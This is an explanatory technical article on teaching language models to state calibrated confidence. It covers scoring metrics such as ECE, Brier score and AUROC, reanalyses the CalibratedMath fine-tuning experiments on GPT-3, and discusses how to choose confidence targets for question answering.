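# Teaching Language Models to State Their Uncertainty in Arithmetic and Question Answering

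## What stated uncertainty is and how it is scored

Large language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Their wrong answers are fluent and usually sound as confident as their right ones. Since 2022, researchers have trained models to write, next to each answer, how likely it is to be correct. This number or phrase is the model's stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence.

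*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) includes the question "What is 952 − 55?" A model could reply "897, confidence 61%", or "897, medium confidence", or "I don't know". The percentage is the most useful reply to a reader with something at stake, who can weigh it against the harm a wrong answer would do and can check, over many answers, whether those given 61% confidence are correct 61% of the time. A phrase is easier to read but has no fixed numerical value, so Lin and colleagues mapped five words to bands 20 percentage points wide and used the midpoint of each band as the word's value, with "medium" counting as 50%. "I don't know" is an abstention, in which the model declines to answer because it is uncertain, rather than because the request is harmful. Abstaining protects the reader from a wrong answer, but here it also withholds 897, which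 is correct, and the reader learns only that the model's confidence fell below some cut-off.

In models without special training, the three replies mostly do not express the same quantity. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels, and for a decision to answer or pass. The last format scored +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass, so answering has a positive expected score when the probability *p* of being right satisfies *p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 2/3. Of 15,000 numerical responses, 13,121 gave 90 or more, and in 26.8% of those cases the same model then passed. Rank correlations between formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.60 was the threshold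 the researchers had set in advance. The models all came from one family and had at most 7 billion parameters, but the results suggest that a finding about numbers needs a fresh test before anyone applies it to phrases or abstentions.

### Why the probability of the words is not enough

A language model already computes probabilities, so it is natural to ask why it should need to state one. For each token $s_i$ of an answer $s$ to a question $x$, the model assigns a probability given everything before it, and the product is the probability of the whole answer:

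$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

A model assigns a probability to each string it could produce, and several strings can make the same claim. In an example from *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), a model asked for the capital of France assigns 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The most likely string has a probability of only 0.5, but the model assigns 0.9 to the claim that the capital is Paris. Adding up the probabilities of paraphrases works for a one-word answer, but Lin and colleagues point out that a complicated claim has a vast set of paraphrases with no clear boundary. Length adds to the problem by lowering a string's probability, since each additional token multiplies it by another factor below one.

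When a question has many right answers, the probability a model assigns to one answer no longer indicates how likely that answer is to be correct. For example, a model asked for any prime number below 208 might spread its probability evenly over the 46 correct choices. Each choice would then get about 2%, even though the model is certain to give a correct answer.

The problem nearly disappears when the answers are lettered options. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large models at the AI company Anthropic gave well-calibrated probabilities to the letters in multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt listed the options first. Each option is then a single token, so its probability isn't split among paraphrases as it can be with open questions.

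Lin and colleagues compared three sources of confidence in 2022, and later work still uses all of them. The first is the answer probability just described, adjusted for length, which needs no training. The second is the probability the model gives to the token "True" when shown its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues studied the same quantity under the name P(True); a plainer name is *self-evaluation score*. They showed the model a question and a proposed answer, then asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability the model gives to (A). Because the question is about the claim, the probability is no longer divided among different wordings of the same answer. Without worked examples in the prompt, scores for typical answers were close to 50%, and calibration became reasonable only when the prompt included examples.

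Stated confidence is the third source. It needs only text, so it works for systems that hide their token probabilities or that use a search engine and have no tractable probability for the final output. An ordinary user can ask for it. But "61%" is just more generated text, and nothing in ordinary training connects it to how often the model is right. Lin and colleagues taught GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, to connect the two by training it on arithmetic.

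### Calibration

Write $c$ for the confidence attached to an answer and $y$ for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition of perfect calibration:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Of a hundred answers at 80%, eighty should be right. Nobody can verify this exactly from a finite test, because few answers share any one confidence value, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in it:

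$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers and $B_m$ is the $m$-th of $M$ bins. A lower ECE is better. Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%. It gets four of the first group right and two of the second, so its accuracy is 0.8 and 0.4 respectively. The ECE is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15. The model is overconfident in both groups.

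Guo and colleagues divided the confidence scale into bins of equal width. Lin and colleagues instead put the same number of answers in every bin, so the weighted average becomes a plain average, and called the result the mean absolute deviation calibration error (MAD). Kadavath and colleagues also used bins with equal numbers of answers but called the result ECE, and some recent papers call it adaptive ECE. In the ten-answer example the two groups are the same size, so both versions give 0.15. On real data, the choice of bins can change the score considerably. Ghosh and colleagues tested a small classifier that read confidence from the model's internal activations, and on the same 842 questions it scored 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten. Small differences in ECE between papers are therefore not very reliable.

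### Discrimination, and why a perfect ECE can be worthless

Six of the ten answers were right. If the model had written 60% every time, all ten answers would fall into one bin with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6, and the ECE would be zero. The reader would learn the model's average accuracy but not which answers to doubt.

What has gone missing is discrimination, the degree to which right answers carry higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

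$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

The original example has six right answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2, and the other 10 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. If every answer had 60% confidence, every pair would be a tie and the AUROC would be 0.5, the value for pure chance.

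The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lin and colleagues report it as mean squared error (MSE). In the example, a right answer given at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60% confidence, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total over ten answers is 2.25, so the score is 0.225. Stating 60% for every answer scores 0.24, which is slightly worse even though its calibration is perfect.

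A decomposition from weather forecasting explains the result. The Brier score equals calibration error (here computed with squared gaps) minus resolution, plus a term for the difficulty of the test. Resolution is the spread of the groups' accuracies around the overall accuracy. For the original ten answers, the score is 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.225. The constant forecaster has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is 0.240. The difficulty term depends only on the share of right answers, so a perfectly calibrated model can still have a Brier score well above zero.

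Now suppose someone rewrites every 90% as 80% and every 60% as 40%.

| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five, 60% for five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% for all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 80% for five, 40% for five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The relabelling removes the calibration error and leaves the AUROC unchanged, since the answers stay in the same order. Calibration is therefore easier to repair than discrimination, because anyone with a few hundred marked answers can do it after training. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that an order-preserving correction cut the ECE of four models' stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to at most 0.032. The main weakness was discrimination, with AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for a measure built from token probabilities.

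Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern on their 842 questions. Stated confidence, after recalibration, had an ECE of 0.037. Agreement among ten sampled answers had a higher ECE, 0.070, but twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The recalibrated stated confidence had a low ECE largely because it stayed near the models' average accuracy. A score can also rank answers fairly well but be poorly calibrated. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used the average probability of the answer tokens as a confidence score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. This score had an AUROC of 0.72 but an ECE of 0.36. Because ECE alone is not enough to judge a confidence score, papers such as *CALIBER* (2026) now report ECE, Brier score and AUROC together.

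### Scoring rules that reward the truth

A scoring rule is any formula that turns a confidence and an outcome into a score. It is proper if the expected score is best when the confidence equals the true probability of being right. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true probability is $p$ and the model writes $q$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

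The model cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only at $q = p$, so overstating and understating confidence both worsen the expected score.

Some alternatives that seem harmless fail this test. One is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, without the square. If $p$ is 0.6, stating 60% gives an average penalty of 0.48 and stating 100% gives 0.40, so a model trained on this penalty would learn to state 100%. Under the Brier score, the same two reports give average penalties of 0.24 and 0.40. Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −log *q* for a right answer and −log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. This penalty grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

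ECE is not a proper scoring rule, because reports other than the true probability can also minimize it. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Calibration Is Not Enough* with simulated questions of varying difficulty. A forecaster that always gave 50%, the average accuracy, scored an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.5. Another forecaster, which used only the difficulty of each question and not the answer, reached an AUROC of 0.83 with almost no calibration error. Good scores on all three metrics therefore do not establish that a model has evaluated its own answer.

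### Coverage

Abstentions need their own bookkeeping. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and it belongs next to the error rate among those answers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{answered}}{\text{asked}}, \qquad \text{selective error} = \frac{\text{answered wrongly}}{\text{answered}}$$

If the model in the example answers everything, coverage is 100% and the error rate is 40%. If it answers only when its stated confidence is 90%, coverage falls to 50% and the error rate to 20%. It would have answered two of the five declined questions correctly, and those two count as over-abstention. A model that writes 60% every time cannot trade coverage for a lower error rate, since any cut-off keeps all ten answers or none.

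A model can easily do well on error rate or coverage alone. For example, it will make few mistakes if it declines nearly everything. *SelectiveNet* (2019), a paper on classifiers with a built-in option to decline, therefore describes performance by a curve of error against coverage. A user can set a tolerable error rate and seek the highest coverage, or set the coverage and seek the lowest error.

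### Two ways to train a model

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further to reproduce example outputs. Each example pairs a prompt with a desired output, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make every token of that output more probable. To teach stated confidence, an example contains a question, the model's own answer and a confidence target, which is the value or phrase the model should learn to write. The method can be no better than these targets, which the experimenter has to estimate because nobody can observe the true probability that a model will answer a given question correctly. Training also treats the target as tokens rather than a quantity, so when the target is 61%, an output of 60% counts as wrong, much as 10% would. The self-evaluation score avoids this difficulty because its target is either "True" or "False". The training penalty is then the logarithmic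 score, which moves the probability of "True" toward the actual rate of correct answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses instead of copying examples, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a common variant in which the model produces a group of responses to one question and training compares each reward with the group's average. The usual reward for mathematics and factual questions is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), though *correctness-only reinforcement learning* is a plainer name. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer the model was sure of, and "I don't know" gets the same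 reward as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. The obvious remedy is to add a proper scoring rule to the reward. Lin and colleagues considered this the more principled approach in 2022, but used supervised fine-tuning because OpenAI's interface made it easier.

### Calibration is not honesty

All of these scores are calculated from a confidence and an outcome, regardless of where the confidence came from. Lin and colleagues call a model honest if it can communicate in words everything it represents internally, without misrepresenting any of it. By that definition, a calibrated model could be dishonest, because it could imitate a well-calibrated speaker whose assessments don't correspond to anything in the model's own internal state. A model could also be honest but miscalibrated, for example if it writes "90%" because that is its internal estimate, but is right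 80% of the time. Kadavath and colleagues instead use "honesty" as an umbrella term that includes calibration, truthfulness and self-knowledge.

Lin and colleagues chose arithmetic partly to make imitating people difficult. GPT-3 outscored most humans on a computer security quiz but did much worse than they do on arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 × 7, so a model that copied human expressions of doubt would be confident about the wrong questions. They concluded that good calibration across diverse questions would make dishonest reporting unlikely. This is a reasonable argument that the model isn't copying human speakers, but it is weaker against the possibility that the model has learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Kadavath and colleagues raised that possibility about their own experiments the same year.

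## Fine-tuning GPT-3 to state confidence in arithmetic answers

To connect the percentage GPT-3 wrote with its actual accuracy, Lin and colleagues needed questions that it would sometimes get right and sometimes wrong, with answers that a program could check. They built CalibratedMath, a suite of short arithmetic questions divided into 21 types, or tasks. Most tasks have several levels of difficulty, called sub-tasks, which depend on the number of digits and the number format ("1000" or "1,000"). Addition has 24 sub-tasks, and the whole suite has 196.

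| Group | Tasks | Sub-tasks | Typical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | 7 | 109 | 14 + 27; 10,248 rounded to the nearest 10; the next number after 4, 14, 24, 34 |
| Multiply-divide | 8 | 71 | 8 × 64; the remainder when 515 is divided by 8; 25% of 1,024 |
| Multi-answer | 6 | 16 | any prime below 100; two numbers that sum to 25; a multiple of 7 between 80 and 99 |

GPT-3's mistakes on these questions were very different from people's, which was part of the reason for choosing arithmetic. Most people would find 58 − 7 easier than 517 − 898, but GPT-3 got 67% of questions like 517 − 898 right and only 44% of questions like "What is 7 less than 58?" It got 36% of sums of three small numbers right, and gave 17 as the answer to 6 + 5 + 7.

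The suite also needed a model about as capable as GPT-3. The researchers tried GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Both made so many mistakes that stating 0% confidence after every answer would have been reasonably well calibrated.

### Making the confidence targets

The training examples came from the Add-subtract group. For each of its 109 sub-tasks, the researchers drew 100 random questions and recorded GPT-3's answers, with no worked examples in the prompt. They used greedy decoding, so the model always output its most probable next token. They kept these answers unchanged, including the mistakes, because they wanted GPT-3 to state its confidence more accurately, not to improve its answers.

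Every answer in a sub-task $T$ received the same confidence target, GPT-3's accuracy on that sub-task:

$$\hat{p}_T = \frac{\text{right answers in } T}{\text{all answers in } T}, \qquad \text{target} = \lfloor 100\,\hat{p}_T \rfloor \%$$

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. For example, GPT-3 correctly answered "What is 23 − 22?", and its accuracy on that sub-task was 91%, so the training example consists of the question, the answer 1 and the text "Confidence: 91%". About 9% of the examples from this sub-task contain a wrong answer, and their target confidence is also 91%.

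A model that learned these targets perfectly would be well calibrated on the training questions, but its confidence could distinguish right answers from wrong ones only through differences between sub-tasks, not within a sub-task. Its Brier score on a sub-task would be $\hat{p}_T(1-\hat{p}_T)$, which is 0.08 at 91% accuracy and 0.25 at 50%.

The target can be far from the truth for a particular answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of 10 × 10 = 100. GPT-3 failed at most two-digit multiplications, so this answer would get a low target even though it is right and the question is among the easiest in the sub-task. Suppose the accuracy on the sub-task is 5%. Training then pushes the model to write 5% after "100", which would give a Brier penalty of (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90 on that answer. Writing 99% would bring the penalty close to zero but would count as an error against the target. The Add-subtract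 group has the same weakness, since 500 + 300 gets the same target as 587 + 346 because the numbers have the same number of digits.

Newer models' accuracy also varies a good deal among problems with the same number of digits. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had almost mastered multiplication of numbers up to about 15, but relied on incomplete memorization from about 15 to 25. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) had small open models multiply without written working. Products with no carrying, such as 40 × 22, were easier than those with several carries, such as 99 × 55. Splitting sub-tasks by the number of carries would improve the confidence targets somewhat. Setting or scoring confidence separately for each answer would address the problem more directly. *ConfTuner* (2025) does this by comparing the model's confidence in each answer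 with whether that answer was right.

Lin and colleagues knew of the problem and partly worked around it. If a sub-task has two questions and the model answers only one correctly, the target for both is 50%. A model that wrote 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one would have a perfect Brier score, but further training would pull both values toward 50%. The researchers therefore tracked the Brier score against the actual outcomes as well as the fit to the targets. They ended training after about 2,700 of the roughly 10,000 examples, when the Brier score stopped improving, although the fit to the targets was still getting better.

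### The test on unfamiliar questions

The researchers then had the fine-tuned model state its confidence in answers to the other two groups of questions, which it had not seen in training. They compared its percentages with the probability GPT-3 assigned to its answer, a self-evaluation score fine-tuned on the same Add-subtract questions, and a constant guess. The constant guess gave every answer the same value, chosen to give the best Brier score on the training set.

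The table gives all results of this comparison multiplied by 100, so 22.0 means a Brier score of 0.220. MAD is the calibration error computed with equal numbers of answers in each bin. Lower scores are better throughout.

| Source of confidence | Multi-answer: Brier | Multi-answer: MAD | Multiply-divide: Brier | Multiply-divide: MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in numbers (fine-tuned) | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
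| Answer probability (no training) | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Self-evaluation score (fine-tuned) | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant guess | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

Stated confidence is clearly the best method on Multi-answer but the worst on Multiply-divide, where even the constant guess has a slightly better Brier score and less than half the calibration error. Lin and colleagues nevertheless introduced these results by claiming that stated confidence "generalizes well to both eval sets". They softened this to "reasonably well" in the same paragraph, and in their discussion credited GPT-3 only with "some ability" to generalize its calibration.

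To judge the claim, it helps to know how far the model's confidence had to move. The constant guess provides this. If the constant is $c$ and GPT-3's accuracy on a test set is $a$, then

$$\text{MAD} = |c - a|, \qquad \text{Brier} = (c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

Solving these equations with the scores in the table gives a constant of about 26%, which is also GPT-3's accuracy on the training questions. Its accuracy was about 57% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide, so a well-calibrated model had to more than double its average confidence on the first set and cut it by about a third on the second.

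On Multi-answer, the fine-tuned model partly adjusted its confidence to the easier questions. Its confidence was still too low, but the average gap was 16.4 points, so its mean confidence must have been at least 41%, well above the training set's 26%. This is evidence of generalization, since training did not show the model that naming a number below 621 is easier than subtracting. The self-evaluation score was too low by an average of 38.4 points, so its mean may have been only about 19%.

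The margin over the answer probability is less impressive because Multi-answer questions put that measure at a disadvantage, as in the example of the primes below 208. Newer models behave similarly. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that as the number of correct answers rose, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B became more accurate, but most measures of its confidence fell.

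The self-evaluation score does not have this disadvantage, so comparing stated confidence with it is fairer, though still uneven. The researchers could stop training stated confidence when the Brier score on the training set levelled off. They had no such signal for the self-evaluation score, which was already being trained on individual outcomes, and they suspected that it overfitted as a result.

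The self-evaluation score may also have ranked the answers well but been poorly calibrated. Moving each bin's confidence to the bin's true accuracy lowers the Brier score by the average squared gap between them, which is at least the square of the MAD. On Multi-answer, this correction would lower the Brier score from 22.0 to 19.3 or less for stated confidence, and from 33.7 to 19.0 or less for the self-evaluation score. A constant guess of 57%, the actual accuracy, would score about 24.5. Both measures therefore contained useful information about which answers were right, and the large difference between them in the table could be almost entirely a difference in calibration.

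The overall level of a model's stated confidence still matters to a reader who has only that number to go on. Correcting the level requires answers to the new kind of question that have been marked right or wrong, and someone who had those would not need the model's calibration to generalize.

The number version failed more clearly on Multiply-divide. Only 18% of the answers were right, so writing 0% every time would have given a MAD of about 18, slightly better than the model's 19.0. The researchers note that a constant guess should do well here because accuracy on the two groups differs by less than 10 points. That explains why a constant is hard to beat, but not why a trained model that could see the question and the answer did worse than one. The same correction of levels would lower the Brier score from 15.5 to 11.9 or less, compared with 14.6 for a constant that matched the true accuracy.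 The model therefore had some ability to pick out the better answers, even though the numbers it wrote were poor.

The researchers also reversed the experiment, training on Multiply-divide and testing on the other groups. The number version then scored 17.0 on Add-subtract, better than the constant guess (20.1) but worse than the answer probability (15.5). On Multi-answer it scored 36.3, slightly better than the answer probability (37.4) and much better than the self-evaluation score (43.9). But its MAD there was 40.7, slightly worse than the constant guess. With a MAD that large, its mean confidence could have been about 17%, no higher than accuracy in training. Lin and colleagues explain that targets above 50% were very rare in this training set, while most Multi-answer tasks needed them. Their results also suggest that the fine-tuned model could write a percentage such as "96%" only if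 that exact value had appeared in training. A training set of mostly hard questions therefore gives the model few high percentages it can use.

The results support a narrower claim than the paper's. Fine-tuning on one kind of arithmetic taught GPT-3 to give higher confidence to some easier questions of another kind, provided the training targets covered enough of the confidence scale. It did not reliably teach the model to write accurate percentages. The researchers also acknowledge that the training and test questions were all short arithmetic problems in the same format, so the shift between them was modest in that respect.

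### Words, names and two sets of scores

The second version of the experiment replaced percentages with five words, from "lowest" to "highest". The researchers then tried five arbitrary names instead: "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom". The names worked very slightly better, so the researchers used names in all the reported experiments with words. GPT-3 evidently didn't need the ordinary meaning of "low" or "high", because it learned from the training examples which label went with which questions. A user would need to know what confidence level each name stood for to read the output.

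The paper gives two sets of scores for what appears to be one fine-tuned model. The Brier scores are 22.0 and 15.5 in the comparison with token probabilities, but 29.0 and 12.7 in a later comparison with simpler predictors. An appendix that scores numbers and words separately shows that the first set belongs to the number version and the second to the word version. The MAD figures match as well, although Lin and colleagues never mention the switch. The next table compares both versions with the simpler predictors.

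| Predictor | Multi-answer: Brier | Multi-answer: MAD | Multiply-divide: Brier | Multiply-divide: MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in numbers | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Stated confidence in words | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Surface features of the question | 29.7 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| Linear probe on embeddings | 31.2 | 30.1 | 14.0 | 14.2 |

The version that states confidence in numbers did much better than the word version on Multi-answer, but the word version did better on Multiply-divide. The word version is stronger evidence of generalization because its Brier score beat the constant guess on both sets (29.0 against 34.1 on Multi-answer, and 12.7 against 15.3 on Multiply-divide). It still did worse than both token-based measures on Multiply-divide.

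Part of the difference comes from having only five labels. Greedy decoding turns each output into 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The researchers also tried averaging the confidence values of the labels the model might have written, weighted by the labels' probabilities. If the model gives equal probability to the labels for 70% and 50%, the result is 60%. On Multi-answer this improved the word version's Brier score from 29.0 to 26.0 and the number version's from 22.0 to 21.5. On Multiply-divide it left the word version's Brier score unchanged and raised its MAD from 10.6 to 13.3. Averaging also requires token probabilities, which stated confidence was supposed to make unnecessary.

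### Fifty examples in the prompt

GPT-3 could do much of this without fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues also tried putting between 1 and 50 examples from the Add-subtract set into the prompt, each with an answer and a target confidence, and then asking for GPT-3's confidence in an answer from one of the test sets. They drew new examples at random for every question because, with a fixed set, GPT-3 tended to copy the confidence in the most recent example.

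GPT-3's confidence was visibly miscalibrated when the prompt contained only a few examples. Calibration began to improve at 25 examples, and at 50 the calibration curves were close to those of the fine-tuned model, which had trained on more than 2,500. The comparison somewhat favours prompting, because the researchers averaged over GPT-3's five most probable tokens in the prompt experiment but used greedy decoding for the fine-tuned model. They report that averaging makes the most difference when there are few examples.

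The fifty examples in the prompt can cover fewer than half of the 109 training sub-tasks, and none came from the test groups. The researchers argue that GPT-3 could hardly have learned from so few examples which properties make a new question difficult. They suggest that the model already had internal features related to its chance of being right, and that it learned from the examples which of these to express. This is plausible and would also explain why fine-tuning needed only 2,700 examples. But the prompt also contains simpler information, such as the usual level of confidence and the fact that questions with longer numbers deserve less confidence.

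### What the fine-tuned model had learned

The fine-tuned model's stated confidence was not just a copy of the probability GPT-3 gave to its answer. On Multi-answer, the stated percentages were far better calibrated than those probabilities. Across the sub-tasks of Multiply-divide, a high Brier score for stated confidence was only moderately likely to coincide with a high one for answer probability, whereas the scores for confidence stated in numbers and in words agreed closely. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites similar later evidence from newer models. Stated confidence also missed some of the information in the answer probability, which did better than both fine-tuned versions on Multiply-divide without any training.

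Another possibility is that GPT-3 had learned a few rules of thumb about difficulty, such as giving lower confidence for longer numbers. To test this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. They used the number of digits, the operation and the number format as features, and trained it on the same targets as GPT-3. The word version of stated confidence beat the regression on all four scores, but their Brier scores on Multi-answer were almost level, at 29.0 for the word version and 29.7 for the regression. The number version had a much larger advantage on Multi-answer, with a Brier score of 22.0, but its MAD on Multiply-divide was slightly worse than the regression's.

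The regression was also a weak baseline on unfamiliar questions. One of its features was the operation, but it was fitted only to addition, subtraction and similar tasks, so it had no basis for estimating how prime numbers or remainders affect difficulty. GPT-3's pretraining data covered both, so it could have used a richer rule about which kinds of question are hard without assessing its own answers. The result excludes only the particular rules that the researchers tested, as they acknowledged in the slides for a talk on the work.

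The remaining explanation is that fine-tuning drew on features GPT-3 already had. The researchers looked for these features in embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. They embedded each question together with GPT-3's answer and trained a linear probe to predict from the embedding whether the answer was right. A linear probe only computes a weighted combination of its inputs, so if it succeeds, the embedding must already contain the relevant information in a fairly accessible form.

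On Multiply-divide, the probe did somewhat better than the constant guess by Brier score (14.0 against 15.3) but worse by MAD (14.2 against 8.5). On Multi-answer it scored 31.2, worse than even the surface features. A two-dimensional projection of the embeddings also separated right from wrong answers on Multiply-divide reasonably well after five passes of training. The embeddings came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to recognize texts with similar meanings, not from the model that produced the answers. Lin and colleagues expected the original model to give similar results.

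Even a successful probe would not show that GPT-3 can assess a particular answer. GPT-3 got nearly every question wrong in many sub-tasks, so a probe could separate many right answers from wrong ones by recognizing only the type of question. The targets have the same limitation, because they are identical for right and wrong answers within a sub-task. Good scores on them show that the model can estimate how well it does on a kind of question. To show that it can also assess a particular answer, researchers would have to compare right and wrong answers to equally difficult questions, and later work has devised more direct tests of this. When Lin and colleagues asked in their slides whether the fine-tuned model used features of the original one, they answered "Maybe", which describes the evidence better than the paper's firmer wording.

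### The same arithmetic on newer models

No rerun of CalibratedMath on a newer model appears to have been published, and the original suite would be of little use for testing the strongest ones. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten language models 220 problems, which were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three models' errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. CalibratedMath's questions are much shorter, so such a model could probably write 100% after every answer and be almost perfectly calibrated. The suite would then be as uninformative as it was for GPT-J, which got too few answers right.

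Those models had up to 32,768 tokens to work with, while GPT-3 had to answer immediately. Arithmetic remains difficult for models without room for intermediate steps. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on problems where the first 15 significant digits had to be right. With maximal reasoning, it got 97.8% of multiplications and 91.4% of divisions right, but with minimal reasoning it got only 14.2% and 6.6%. Its accuracy on addition fell less, from 98.4% to 76.6%. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) asked models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to give only the sum of two numbers, and most already got a noticeable share wrong at 20 digits.

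Small models struggle with much shorter numbers. In Bolton and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, got 56.4% of all multiplications right and 26.5% of those with two three-digit numbers. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so a reader could not easily spot them by their size. Small models, or large ones that must answer immediately, would still produce the mix of right and wrong answers that Lin and colleagues needed.

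A similar test of the strongest models would need numbers hundreds of digits long if the models had enough tokens to reason. Mistakes at that length are rare but no easier to notice. Mohsenvand reports that GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong sums were complete answers in the same form as its correct ones, and that the model had not run short of tokens.

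## Choosing the confidence a model is trained to state

Lin and colleagues could give every question in an arithmetic sub-task the same confidence target, because GPT-3's accuracy on the sub-task was easy to measure. General-knowledge questions are harder to group by accuracy. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What is the capital of Palau?" look alike, but a model may get one right on nearly every attempt and the other almost never. Each question therefore needs its own target, and arguably each answer does too.

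Suppose a small model answers the question about Australia ten times, choosing tokens with some randomness. It writes "Sydney" six times, "Canberra" three times and "Melbourne" once. Under greedy decoding, which removes the randomness, it writes "Sydney". The right answer is Canberra. An experimenter could derive very different targets from these samples, depending on the signal.

| Signal | Target after "Sydney" | Target after "Canberra" | What it requires |
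|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation score | whatever the model gives to "true", perhaps 70% | perhaps 40% | one extra query per answer |
| Agreement | 60% | 30% | many samples and a check for equal meaning |
| Success rate | 30% | 30% | many samples and the right answer |
| Right/wrong label | 0% | 100% | one sample and the right answer |

### How each signal errs

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, give definitions of agreement and success rate that make the difference plain. Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be the sampled answers to a question $q$, and $\tilde r$ the answer from greedy decoding. Then

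$$\text{agreement}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[r_j \text{ means the same as } \tilde r], \qquad \text{success rate}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[r_j \text{ is right}]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Agreement needs no answer key, so an experimenter can compute it for any question. But it measures only how often the model repeats an answer, and a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it. How much this matters depends on the questions. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and twenty samples per question, agreement had an AUROC of 0.90 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but only 0.55 on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. Chance is 0.50. The same model's stated confidence, with ten examples in the prompt and no training, had an AUROC of 0.73 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

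The success rate is the natural target for a model that states its confidence before answering. If the model states its confidence after answering, this target has a smaller version of the sub-task targets' weakness, because every answer to the same question gets the same target, so "Sydney" and "Canberra" both get 30%. Estimates of the success rate are also noisy. If the true rate is 30%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points with ten samples and below 5 with a hundred.

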